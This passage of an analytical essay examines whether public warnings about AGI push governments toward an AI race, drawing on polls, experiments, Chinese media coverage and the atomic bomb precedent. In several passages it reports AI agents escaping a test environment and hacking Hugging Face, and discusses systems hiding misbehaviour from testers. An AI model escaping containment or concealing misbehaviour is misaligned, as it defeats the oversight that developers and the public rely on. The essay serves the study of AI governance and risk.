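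The EU's spending and organisation don't match those words. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies trail the frontier by six to twelve months. They concluded that the EU's AI strategies were increasingly ambitious but lacked the coordination needed to handle AGI. They mainly recommended that von der Leyen commission a report on how to prepare for it. If she had acted on her own forecast as the adviser would, she would have had such a report before the speech.

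One explanation is that the minister believes AGI is close but doesn't think the first to build it will win for good. The EU may be the best example of a government with this combination of beliefs. Negele and colleagues warn mostly about deep dependence on foreign AI and economic marginalisation, which resemble the minister's fears, though they also discuss large shifts in military power.

Another explanation is that she doesn't fully believe the forecast. Including it in a budget speech helps to justify a larger and more flexible budget, and a speaker can say "approach human reasoning" without expecting a machine that could replace a civil servant. The Action Plan also includes "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models, so the Commission wants some frontier capacity. These look like an attempt to avoid relying on American companies, since hardly anyone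 expects a few shared European centres to beat the largest American ones.

The EU may also be unable to race for AGI. It has no army and a small budget, and its member states control their own security policies. Even if its leaders were convinced that AGI was a decisive prize, they might do little more than give speeches and ask for reports. A government's behaviour is good evidence of its beliefs only if it could have behaved otherwise. On AGI, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China currently meet that condition.

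### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted people to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails". In September he had said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, so this was at least a change of tone.

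The Chinese account is shorter and differs in emphasis. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Human control could mean preventing a runaway superintelligence of the kind in the *Qiushi* article, or it could mean Party officials controlling the foreign chatbots that worry Chen.

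Part of the agreement dates to November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The 2026 version extends the idea to other major military actions, but its scope is unclear because Bessent spoke of both "any" military decision and "major" ones. A drone that picks its own target among a dozen trucks would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

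A government holding either belief could sign the Shenzhen agreement. The minister would lose little, because a commander can approve an operation involving thousands of drones. The adviser would lose little too, since the agreement limits how armed forces may use AI but leaves everyone free to build it. A state could keep every promise in the agreement and still train a superintelligence that designed weapons, broke codes and ran its economy. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States must stay ahead.

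The rule would hinder only someone who planned to win a war by letting AI fight faster than people can give orders, and that person could break it secretly while nobody was checking. An agreement to limit the size of training runs, with inspectors in the data centres, would be better evidence of what the two governments believe. Both would have to slow their best companies and admit foreigners to sensitive sites, which is a lot to give up for a government that expects AI to be a general-purpose technology like electricity. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported any such limit.

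## How a warning about AGI can become a reason to race

Suppose a researcher who fears AGI gets half an hour with the industry minister. The minister thinks of AI as a tool for hospitals and factories, so he first persuades her that it could become far more powerful within a few years. He has just started to explain why rushing to build it could ruin everyone, including the country that built it, when their time runs out. She now believes AI could become that powerful but has heard little about the danger of rushing, so that afternoon she asks the security adviser whether the country is spending enough on it.

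Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, describes this kind of failure in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagines a speaker who wants to argue that (a) AI could be really powerful and important within our lifetimes, and (b) building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. Nobody who rejects (a) will care about (b), so the speaker has to begin with (a). But (a) is easier to understand, and the listener may accept it before (b) has sunk in. Karnofsky's imagined listener decides that people or countries he likes must build powerful AI first, and sets out to help them. Karnofsky says he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases but declines to describe them, so readers can't check them.

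Part (a) has become easier to accept since people started using chatbots, because the minister can watch a program do in a minute what takes her staff a morning. Part (b) rests on an argument about how a machine could acquire aims that its makers never intended, and conceal them. The word "dangerous" is also ambiguous. A missile is dangerous to its targets, and a government that hears about a rival's missile usually wants one too. The minister may have understood "dangerous" in this sense, but the researcher meant that AGI could endanger the people who run it, as a reactor with faulty cooling does, and no government wants such a reactor.

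A policymaker could accept a researcher's warning that AGI will be powerful and important without wanting to race. Electricity was powerful and important too, so she might simply buy more hospital software. To reach the decisive-prize view, she must also believe that whoever builds AGI first will keep the lead. The researcher never said so, but a security adviser whose job is to think about rivals may add that claim.

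### Competition and caution

Karnofsky contrasts two frames for thinking about powerful AI. In the competition frame, the main question is whether the right or the wrong people will build it first. In the caution frame, it is whether everyone will lose, either because AI develops dangerous goals and defeats humanity or because people racing for power lock in their own values. People in the competition frame tend to want faster development, more investment in countries or companies they trust, and often a more adversarial foreign policy. People in the caution frame want governments and investors to put less money into AI and rival powers to build trust, perhaps through meetings like the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

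Karnofsky sees merit in both frames but expects people to overrate competition. He worries most about national security officials, who he thinks are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and take little interest in dangers that threaten every country at once.

People who see AGI as a danger and people who see it as a prize both think that powerful AI could determine the future, so it is easy to move from one view to the other. The minister, who expects decades of gradual adoption, would find both views exaggerated. If a warning persuades her that AGI could determine the future, her view moves much closer to the security adviser's, and they differ mainly over whether anyone could control it.

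Karnofsky doesn't want people to say that powerful AI matters and may come soon unless they also explain the danger. He is also wary of calling AI dangerous without explaining how. Listeners take "dangerous" to imply "powerful", and those with only a vague idea of the danger may relax too soon. If developers train their systems until alarming incidents become rare, the public may conclude that the problem is solved, although the systems may only have learned to misbehave where nobody will notice.

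Karnofsky would much rather people explained that AI could turn on those who build it, since this gives the builders a reason to go slowly. He would also have them explain that a system's good behaviour in tests can be misleading, and that developers should have to show a system is safe before they release it. He wants more people to admire alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and to accept that companies may have to put the public ahead of their shareholders. He recommends explaining these ideas in repeated conversations with people who already know the speaker. By his standard, this succeeds only if the listener could defend the idea in a detailed argument, which takes more time than most ministers will give anyone.

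Karnofsky had himself argued, in a series called *The Most Important Century*, that AI could transform the world this century. He published it because he thought people needed to understand (a) before they could do much that was useful, and because he wanted critics to find his mistakes. As precautions, he chose a title about a century, which he expected to excite the wrong people less, and discussed misaligned AI before how soon powerful AI might come. He also ended with an essay against rushing into action, and accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them.

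He rejects the suggestion that raising awareness has done more harm than good. He writes that a world without those efforts might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody in it would have known about the risks. His foundation had paid for some of the efforts, so he isn't a neutral judge. He admits he may have got some of the trade-offs wrong.

### What each kind of warning conveys

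A listener can learn more about AGI from some warnings about AI than from others, and only some warnings give her a reason to slow down. The table sorts five common kinds of warning by what they imply.

| Warning | What a hurried listener may conclude | What it mostly spreads |
|---|---|---|
| AI is taking jobs and harming children | AI can already do people's work, and it needs rules | General-purpose view, with caution about present uses |
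| Criminals or enemies will misuse AI | Our side needs better AI, and theirs should get less | General-purpose view, with caution about access |
| The makers of AGI could lose control of it | AGI is extremely powerful, and perhaps nobody can use it safely | Caution, mixed with the decisive-prize view if she remembers only the power |
| An intelligence explosion may be near | A lead of a few months could matter enormously | Decisive-prize view, with caution if loss of control is central |
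| We must lead in order to be safe | We must lead | Decisive-prize view, with caution postponed |

Warnings about present harms win the most support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would move them to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. A campaign about jobs is unlikely to make anyone race for AGI, because it doesn't present AGI as a prize. But a warning that AI will replace call-centre workers also advertises AI to their employer as a useful tool.

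Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to a security-oriented outlook. People with that outlook may want both to keep AI away from terrorists and to give their own army better AI. Scott Bessent's case for keeping American laboratories at the frontier starts from such a warning.

A forecast of an intelligence explosion contains most of the argument for racing, because when progress is fast, a short lead in time looks like a large lead in capability. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has two endings. In one, AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee brings its AI under control just in time and negotiates a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. A reader who remembers the happier ending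 could reasonably conclude that America's lead made it possible.

Aschenbrenner and Buchanan shared a plan to build a lead and then use some of it to work on safety. A politician can adopt that plan and drop the safety part. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style regulation. Abiri quotes him as an example of policymakers using the race to argue against rules. Cruz's remark doesn't mention AGI, and he may have been thinking only of market share.

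### What experiments show about listeners

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential risk headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

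The warnings had a modest effect, but we can't tell from the results whether people took in (a) or (b). People were asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each disaster, so they might have given a higher answer whether they had concluded that AI was out of control or only that it was powerful.

In an older experiment, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed about 2,000 Americans different messages about the AI race itself. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the results. Some participants read an official's call to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%, while the official's call and Hawking's warning changed little.

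The result is encouraging for people who want to warn about a race, but Hawking described the same danger, so the wording or the messenger may have mattered more than the argument. The experiment was not about AGI. It also can't show how people react when they first hear that there is a race, because Zhang and Dafoe told everyone beforehand, including people who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning.

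A real incident may make (b) easier to grasp. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At the time, the research firm Engagious was running focus groups in which participants turn a dial as they listen to a script, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies had persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. When the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the hack, talk of catastrophic risk no longer seemed like fearmongering, and many participants were horrified.

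Some conservative men in the groups did think in terms of competition, and worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Engagious was looking for the most persuasive case for regulation and published no numbers, so its findings are better evidence that a cautious response is possible than of how common it is.

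A much smaller test, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, surveyed 42 people from a Telegram channel connected with LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. About half first imagined being president on the day advisers reported that a Chinese AI had begun rapidly improving itself. All participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation. Imagining the crisis seems to have raised the estimates, though about 20 people per group are too few to establish much.

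These experimenters mostly measured worry and support for policies. They didn't report whether participants came to believe that the first country to build AGI would keep its lead, so the results aren't direct evidence for or against the idea that warnings spread the decisive-prize view.

### What Chinese readers saw

A warning published in English also reaches China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, examined how Chinese media use such stories by analysing 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western works: Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). All four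 predict superintelligence within a few years and give US-China rivalry a central place.

Chinese coverage stressed the danger and speed of the technology far more than the race. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the two countries, almost always in passing. That share was 60% among sources covering *AI 2027* and 18% among those covering Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news service, published a nearly complete translation of the essay but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. About 85% of the sources took no position on what they described.

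An earlier LessWrong post, which Duff cites, reviewed nine Chinese items on *AI 2027* from the first days after its publication and found much the same. An article that ran on Sina Finance and on The Paper, a state media outlet, announced that a doomsday timeline had arrived and that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027. Its version of the timeline left out China.

Some Chinese readers noticed the race despite these omissions. Duff thinks individual writers and editors made them, partly out of self-censorship and partly because their readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics. Anyone in China who reads English can open the originals. In an early discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where threads about *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views, many people complained that the scenario was biased against China, and a few wanted Beijing to take a harder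 line with Washington. *Situational Awareness* got a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after it came out because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well, so some readers probably first encountered it as the work of a successful investor.

Duff considers the coverage good news, because developers who have read about loss of control are less likely to build advanced systems in ignorance of it. He also thinks the coverage could influence the government, since Matt Sheehan's research suggests that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers study foreign debates and bring ideas from them into regulation. This is plausible, and the November warning in *Qiushi* is consistent with it, but we can't tell from page views what readers believed. In *Survey*, a poll of elite Chinese students, misaligned AI came last among possible causes of human extinction, although 60.7% doubted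 that AI would be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

### Whether fear of AGI leads to restraint

People who favour warning officials can reply that the minister's phone call to the adviser needn't be the final response to the warning. Katzke and Futerman argued that the more powerful people think AGI would be, the more reason they have to fear losing control of it. On this view, officials may have to adopt something like the decisive-prize view before they will consider a treaty. Among the public, people who see more risk in AI do tend to be more supportive of restricting it. In the American survey data behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), perceived risk from AI helped to predict support for slowing it down and for banning some kinds of it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw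 AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it.

The best evidence for this reply comes from the people Karnofsky worried about. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. Of the respondents, 63% expected something like AGI by 2032. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. As a group, respondents leaned towards safety over speed and would not have made highly autonomous general systems a priority. They seem to have taken in both (a) and (b).

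The survey's respondents may not be typical, because more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, whose Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

There are also signs that officials take warnings that AI is dangerous to mean that it is powerful. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the top threats from advanced AI, 72% of respondents chose misuse by adversaries, while 39% chose people gradually ceding control to AI. Respondents also worried that adversaries' AI could erode America's technological superiority, which is a reason to go faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" may refer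 to ordinary faults in military software, but the Pentagon had evidently heard of alignment and was willing to accept poor alignment in order to move faster.

An official could also understand the danger fully and still race, because she fears the rival more. In the contest model in an earlier section, a warning could raise spending even when the listener accepted a 50% chance of losing control. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but they added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han concluded that unsafe play came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just from people's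 taste for risk. If governments behave similarly, a warning about the danger will do more good when it comes with a reason to think the rival will hold back too.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious but mixed precedent for fear leading to restraint. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the non-proliferation movement of the 1950s and 1960s, which helped produce international treaties, to people who remembered the Second World War. But by then two cities had been destroyed, and the United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of warheads. Nobody can point officials to a comparable disaster caused by AGI, though the Hugging Face incident seems to have helped with focus groups.

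### Why the public is a poor stand-in for officials

American voters lean towards caution on AI even when pollsters raise competition with China. In April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups.

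The same public also values American leadership in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated its importance at six or more out of ten. People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many of them simply want to seize the technology's opportunities, which is closer to the minister's view than the adviser's. A year later, 43% of 3,488 adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

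Polls of this kind are some evidence of which parts of a warning are easy to grasp, for officials as well as voters, but much weaker evidence of what officials will do. An adviser who recommends caution may be blamed if a rival pulls ahead, a risk that voters don't take when they answer a poll. Officials also hear from different people than voters do. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, one respondent to the practitioner survey complained of policymakers' "dependence on industry voices" and their lack of any independent capacity to evaluate AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues that voters rank low, as they do AI.

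Researchers have seldom tested messages on people in office. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) found that stories about AI persuaded US state legislators as effectively as expert information did. A vivid scenario such as *AI 2027* might therefore persuade people in government. But those stories were about AI's social, ethical and economic effects, and state legislators don't decide how the US responds to China's military.

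Averages also give too little weight to the people with the most influence. Suppose a warning reaches 1,000 people and makes 700 of them more cautious and 20 keener to race. If five of the 20 control defence budgets and none of the 700 does, the country will probably race harder, even though a survey of all 1,000 would suggest that the warning had clearly worked. Karnofsky is worried about those five, and even a large sample of the public will contain almost nobody like them.

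## How much safety messaging adds to what others already say

The few defence officials Karnofsky worries about matter here only if a warning led them to believe something they otherwise would not have, or to believe it sooner. Some of them might have heard much the same from the head of an AI company a month later.

### What it costs to convince someone early

A warning's marginal effect on racing is how many years earlier it leads states to believe in a decisive prize, multiplied by the extra racing in each of those years. In the contest model, if the states repeat the contest every year, raising both their estimates of the chance of a decisive prize from 5% to 25% adds 4.6 to what each spends per year.

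If a message convinces both governments three years before they would have reached that belief anyway, each spends 13.8 more in total. If the same message convinces them only two months early, each spends about 0.8 more. These figures are illustrative and don't measure any real budget.

A warning raises spending less if it also convinces officials of the danger. If they come to think the winner has a 50% chance of losing control, each state spends about 1.5 more a year instead of 4.6 more. That comes to about 4.4 over three years, or 0.25 over two months.

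For officials who already believe in the prize but have never thought about losing control, the effect reverses. Convincing them, in both states, that the winner has a 50% chance of losing control cuts each state's spending from 7.75 to about 4.6 a year. The same speech can therefore make a race worse or milder, depending on whether officials already believe in the prize.

The calculation wrongly treats all years alike. Extra racing in 2016 could hardly have caused a disaster that year, because no laboratory was close to AGI, but it would have brought forward the chips and companies that make a disaster possible later.

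### What advocates changed about the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a few people persuading governments to race for a weapon that nobody had yet built. Their letters and reports survive, so we can see roughly what each document achieved.

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released spare neutrons, they might split more atoms and set off an explosion. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists keep such results secret. Joliot's group published anyway, and its estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. Two days later two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, told the German war ministry that physics might now yield an explosive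 far more powerful than any existing one. They wrote that the country that used it first would have an "unsurpassable advantage".

Officials in Berlin heard this decisive-prize view more than five months before President Franklin Roosevelt heard anything similar. By then Szilard had given up on secrecy and drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, dated 2 August 1939. It told Roosevelt that very powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it on 11 October. Roosevelt set up a committee, which gave the physicists $6,000 for materials.

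Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had more effect. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. Most physicists who had considered the matter assumed it would take tons of ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was far too low (a bare sphere needs about 50 kg), but an aircraft could still carry the true amount. Their memorandum contained both a warning that no shelter would give effective protection on a large scale and a case for racing to build the bomb, since the best reply to a German one would be to threaten Germany with another.

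The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to study whether an atomic bomb could be built. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of uranium-235, that a plant to produce the uranium would cost about £5 million, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Lyman Briggs, who chaired Roosevelt's uranium committee, locked his copy of the report in a safe. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain that August, he found that Briggs's committee hadn't seen it, so he travelled around the country telling American scientists what it said. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who ran government war research, took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to speed up the work. The US Army took charge of building the plants in 1942, and by the end of the war the project had cost about $2 billion.

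Germany had a two-year start, good physicists and the Czech uranium. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and gave up control of the research. That June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, offered the physicists money and was surprised by how little they asked for. Germany spent about 8 million marks (around $2 million) on the whole effort, a thousandth of what the Americans spent.

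Hearing that a weapon would be decisive was not enough to make a government race to build it. Harteck and Groth's claim was as bold as anything in the AI essays of 2024, but nobody gave the German government a believable estimate of how much material a bomb needed, what it would cost and when it would be ready. The MAUD Committee gave the British and American governments all three estimates. If the parallel holds, the riskiest writing about AGI gives a date and a budget, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays did. A warning that superintelligence could kill everyone is more like the Einstein letter, which led to only $6,000 in funding.

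In April 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, which suggested secret work on a bomb. The secrecy that physicists had finally adopted at Szilard's urging had given Flyorov a clue. Stalin approved a small programme that autumn, but it is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because Soviet spies had already obtained the MAUD findings. The historian David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet leaders grasped the weapon's political importance only after Hiroshima. Within two weeks of the bombing, Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a full-scale project.

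The advocates got governments to begin spending heavily sooner, though perhaps by no more than a year. The physics was public, and the United States had its factories and electricity without them. Even a year mattered, because the first bomb was ready only weeks before Japan surrendered. If Oliphant had stayed at home and the American decision had come six months later, there would probably have been no atomic bomb to use in the war.

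The advocates also couldn't stop the project they had helped to start. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Fear of a German bomb had justified the project, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, who later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, left Los Alamos for this reason, but almost no one else did.

### Who else spreads the belief in 2026

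Szilard and his friends were among the very few people who could have told Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, whereas an American official in late 2026 can often hear about superintelligence from the people who sell AI.

The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2025 policy paper that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", slow for now "but undeniable", and that superintelligence was in sight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added the threat of a rival in a September 2026 essay. He said a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world and wanted Washington to keep its chip controls, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article. He also asked the industry to go more slowly, so the essay combined a warning and a call for restraint with a reason to stay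 ahead.

On 22 November, Meta's Alexandr Wang laid out most of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Wang wrote that the discovery of the atomic bomb was a "homework problem" by comparison. He argued that AI research is much less demanding than this proof, that models will therefore soon automate it, and that progress in weapons, biology and economics could then outrun human understanding. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he also thought it nearly impossible to control an AI 1,000 times smarter than a person.

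In the reported passages, Wang didn't say which country would reach superintelligence first, and he called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable. But a reader who already sees China as a rival needs only one more step to turn his post into an argument for racing. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang also hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

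Elon Musk was briefer. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," he posted the same day, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

The proof may persuade people who distrust all these speakers. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and published about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that checks each logical step mechanically. A day later, Lean users confirmed that the code proves the original statement and contains no unproved assumptions, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated the check. Common Dreams still called the claim unverified. Nobody yet understands why the theorem is true, and that may alarm officials more than the proof does.

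Results like this are good evidence for the early steps of the adviser's argument, that AI can do very hard research and may soon improve itself. They are much weaker evidence for the last step, since a proof in number theory doesn't show that a rival six months behind can never catch up. An official has to get that step from someone's argument or reach it on her own.

A result closer to her job is Anthropic's Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software automatically. When it came out earlier in 2026, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint, and in August Z.ai said that it had. The episode shows that a capability result can cause a race without an essay on superintelligence. It doesn't show that the result spread belief in a decisive prize, because Beijing could fear a tool that breaks into its networks while thinking of AI as a general-purpose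 technology.

Incidents work in a similar way. In September, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. China's *Global Times* picked up the story, and within two days, by 10 September, Guangming Online was carrying it. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the Chinese coverage.

Safety groups also have much less money than the people who describe AI as a race. Transformer reports that a political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times. Most of this messaging is about beating China in general, so it does more to make officials receptive to the idea that AGI is a decisive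 prize than to convey that idea.

### Speakers who learned from each other

Several of the people now spreading the belief got their ideas, their money or their companies from people who were worried about AI, so we can't assume it would have spread just as fast without anyone's warnings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, is the usual example. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" (also reported by DT Next) and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman may have been teasing one of his fiercest critics, but he was in a good position to know why he had started the company.

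Yudkowsky helped DeepMind too. Millicosm's *Book Review*, on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes how founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg attended the Singularity Summit, a gathering of people who expected superintelligence. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, and Thiel backed them. DeepMind went on to make AlphaGo, which prompted South Korea's government to act on AI. DeepMind might well have found another backer. But if it hadn't, or had found one much later, then Yudkowsky unintentionally helped to spread even the minister's modest view of AI, though he wrote nothing about hospitals or factories.

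Repeated endorsements should persuade an official less when they share an origin. Suppose she gives the decisive prize a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and each independent endorsement doubles her odds. Three of them would bring her to 8 to 19, or about 30%. If all three speakers are repeating one argument, she should double her odds only once, to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Wang said after his post that the leaders of other laboratories had already said much of it. An official who counts five chief executives as five independent sources will become far too confident and overspend in the contest.

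Some of the evidence doesn't have this weakness. Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who founded the company that produced it, and an intelligence agency can test Mythos on its own computers. People who believed in AGI early may have made these results possible, but the results are still separate evidence about what AI can do.

The total effect of everything that worried people have said since the early 2000s could be large, because it includes whatever they contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. The effect of one more warning in December 2026 could still be tiny, because the companies now exist and would carry on if every worried person fell silent. People who cite Altman's remark to argue against speaking today are confusing the two, since the remark is evidence about the total effect. The companies' defenders make the reverse mistake if they take today's small effect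 to show that the early warnings were harmless.

### Rough estimates by audience

Nobody has measured how much sooner warnings led any government to believe that AGI is a decisive strategic prize. The table gives guesses for a sustained campaign of warnings that reaches the right people. The numbers for a single article should be much smaller.

The last column uses the contest model's figures for the two powers together. Convincing one adds 2.7 a year to their combined spending, and convincing the other afterwards adds 6.5. The column assumes that listeners accept that AGI is powerful but not that it is dangerous, so it shows a bad case.

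| Audience | Belief comes sooner by | Chance that the campaign convinces them | Expected extra spending by both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, 2015 | 5 years | 5% | 0.7 |
| US officials, 2023 | 1 year | 30% | 0.8 |
| US officials, late 2026 | 2 months | 30% | 0.1 |
| Chinese leaders, late 2026 | 1 year | 10% | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Investors, late 2026 | 1 month or less | 10% | Close to 0 |
| Smaller states, late 2026 | 1 year | 10% | Close to 0 |

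In 2015 almost nobody else was telling American officials about AGI, so anyone who convinced them would have done so years before they came to believe it anyway. But there was little evidence to show them, and officials could easily dismiss the idea, as one of them dismissed Altman's pitch in 2017. By 2023 ChatGPT had made officials curious and they wanted somebody to explain it, so they were easier to convince. Company heads were explaining it too, though, so a warning that year probably brought the belief forward by months rather than years. Weighing the chance of convincing officials against the time gained, the expected effect was about the same in both years.

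By late 2026, an American official who doesn't believe AGI is a decisive strategic prize has usually heard the argument and rejected it. Another safety warning might still persuade her, but something else would probably have done so soon anyway.

Investors have even less to learn from safety groups. The Decoder reported that Meta offered some researchers signing bonuses of several hundred million dollars to join its superintelligence team. To a fund manager, those offers are a clearer sign of AI's potential value than any open letter. Safety warnings could even make her slightly less keen to invest if they led her to expect strict regulation.

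Smaller states are a large audience for safety messaging, though most of them can't race to build AGI. If the government of Portugal or Kenya came to believe that AGI was a decisive prize, it might look for a protector or press for a treaty. A few smaller states control something the racers need, as the Netherlands does with its lithography machines, and their beliefs could affect who gets chips.

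The Chinese row is the least certain. If Beijing would otherwise take three years instead of one to reach the belief, and Washington already held it, the figure in the last column would be about 2, far higher than for any other audience.

### Has the hazard already been spent?

Bostrom's attention hazard works by shortening the search for a dangerous idea, and in Washington that search seems to be over. The belief that AGI is a decisive strategic prize had reached the White House, Congress and the largest technology companies by 2024. In 2026 the heads of those companies were repeating it in public, and officials could hear about AI results on the news. If a warning adds two months of belief to what these sources already produce, each state in the contest loses 0.8 units, or 0.25 if the warning also conveys the danger.

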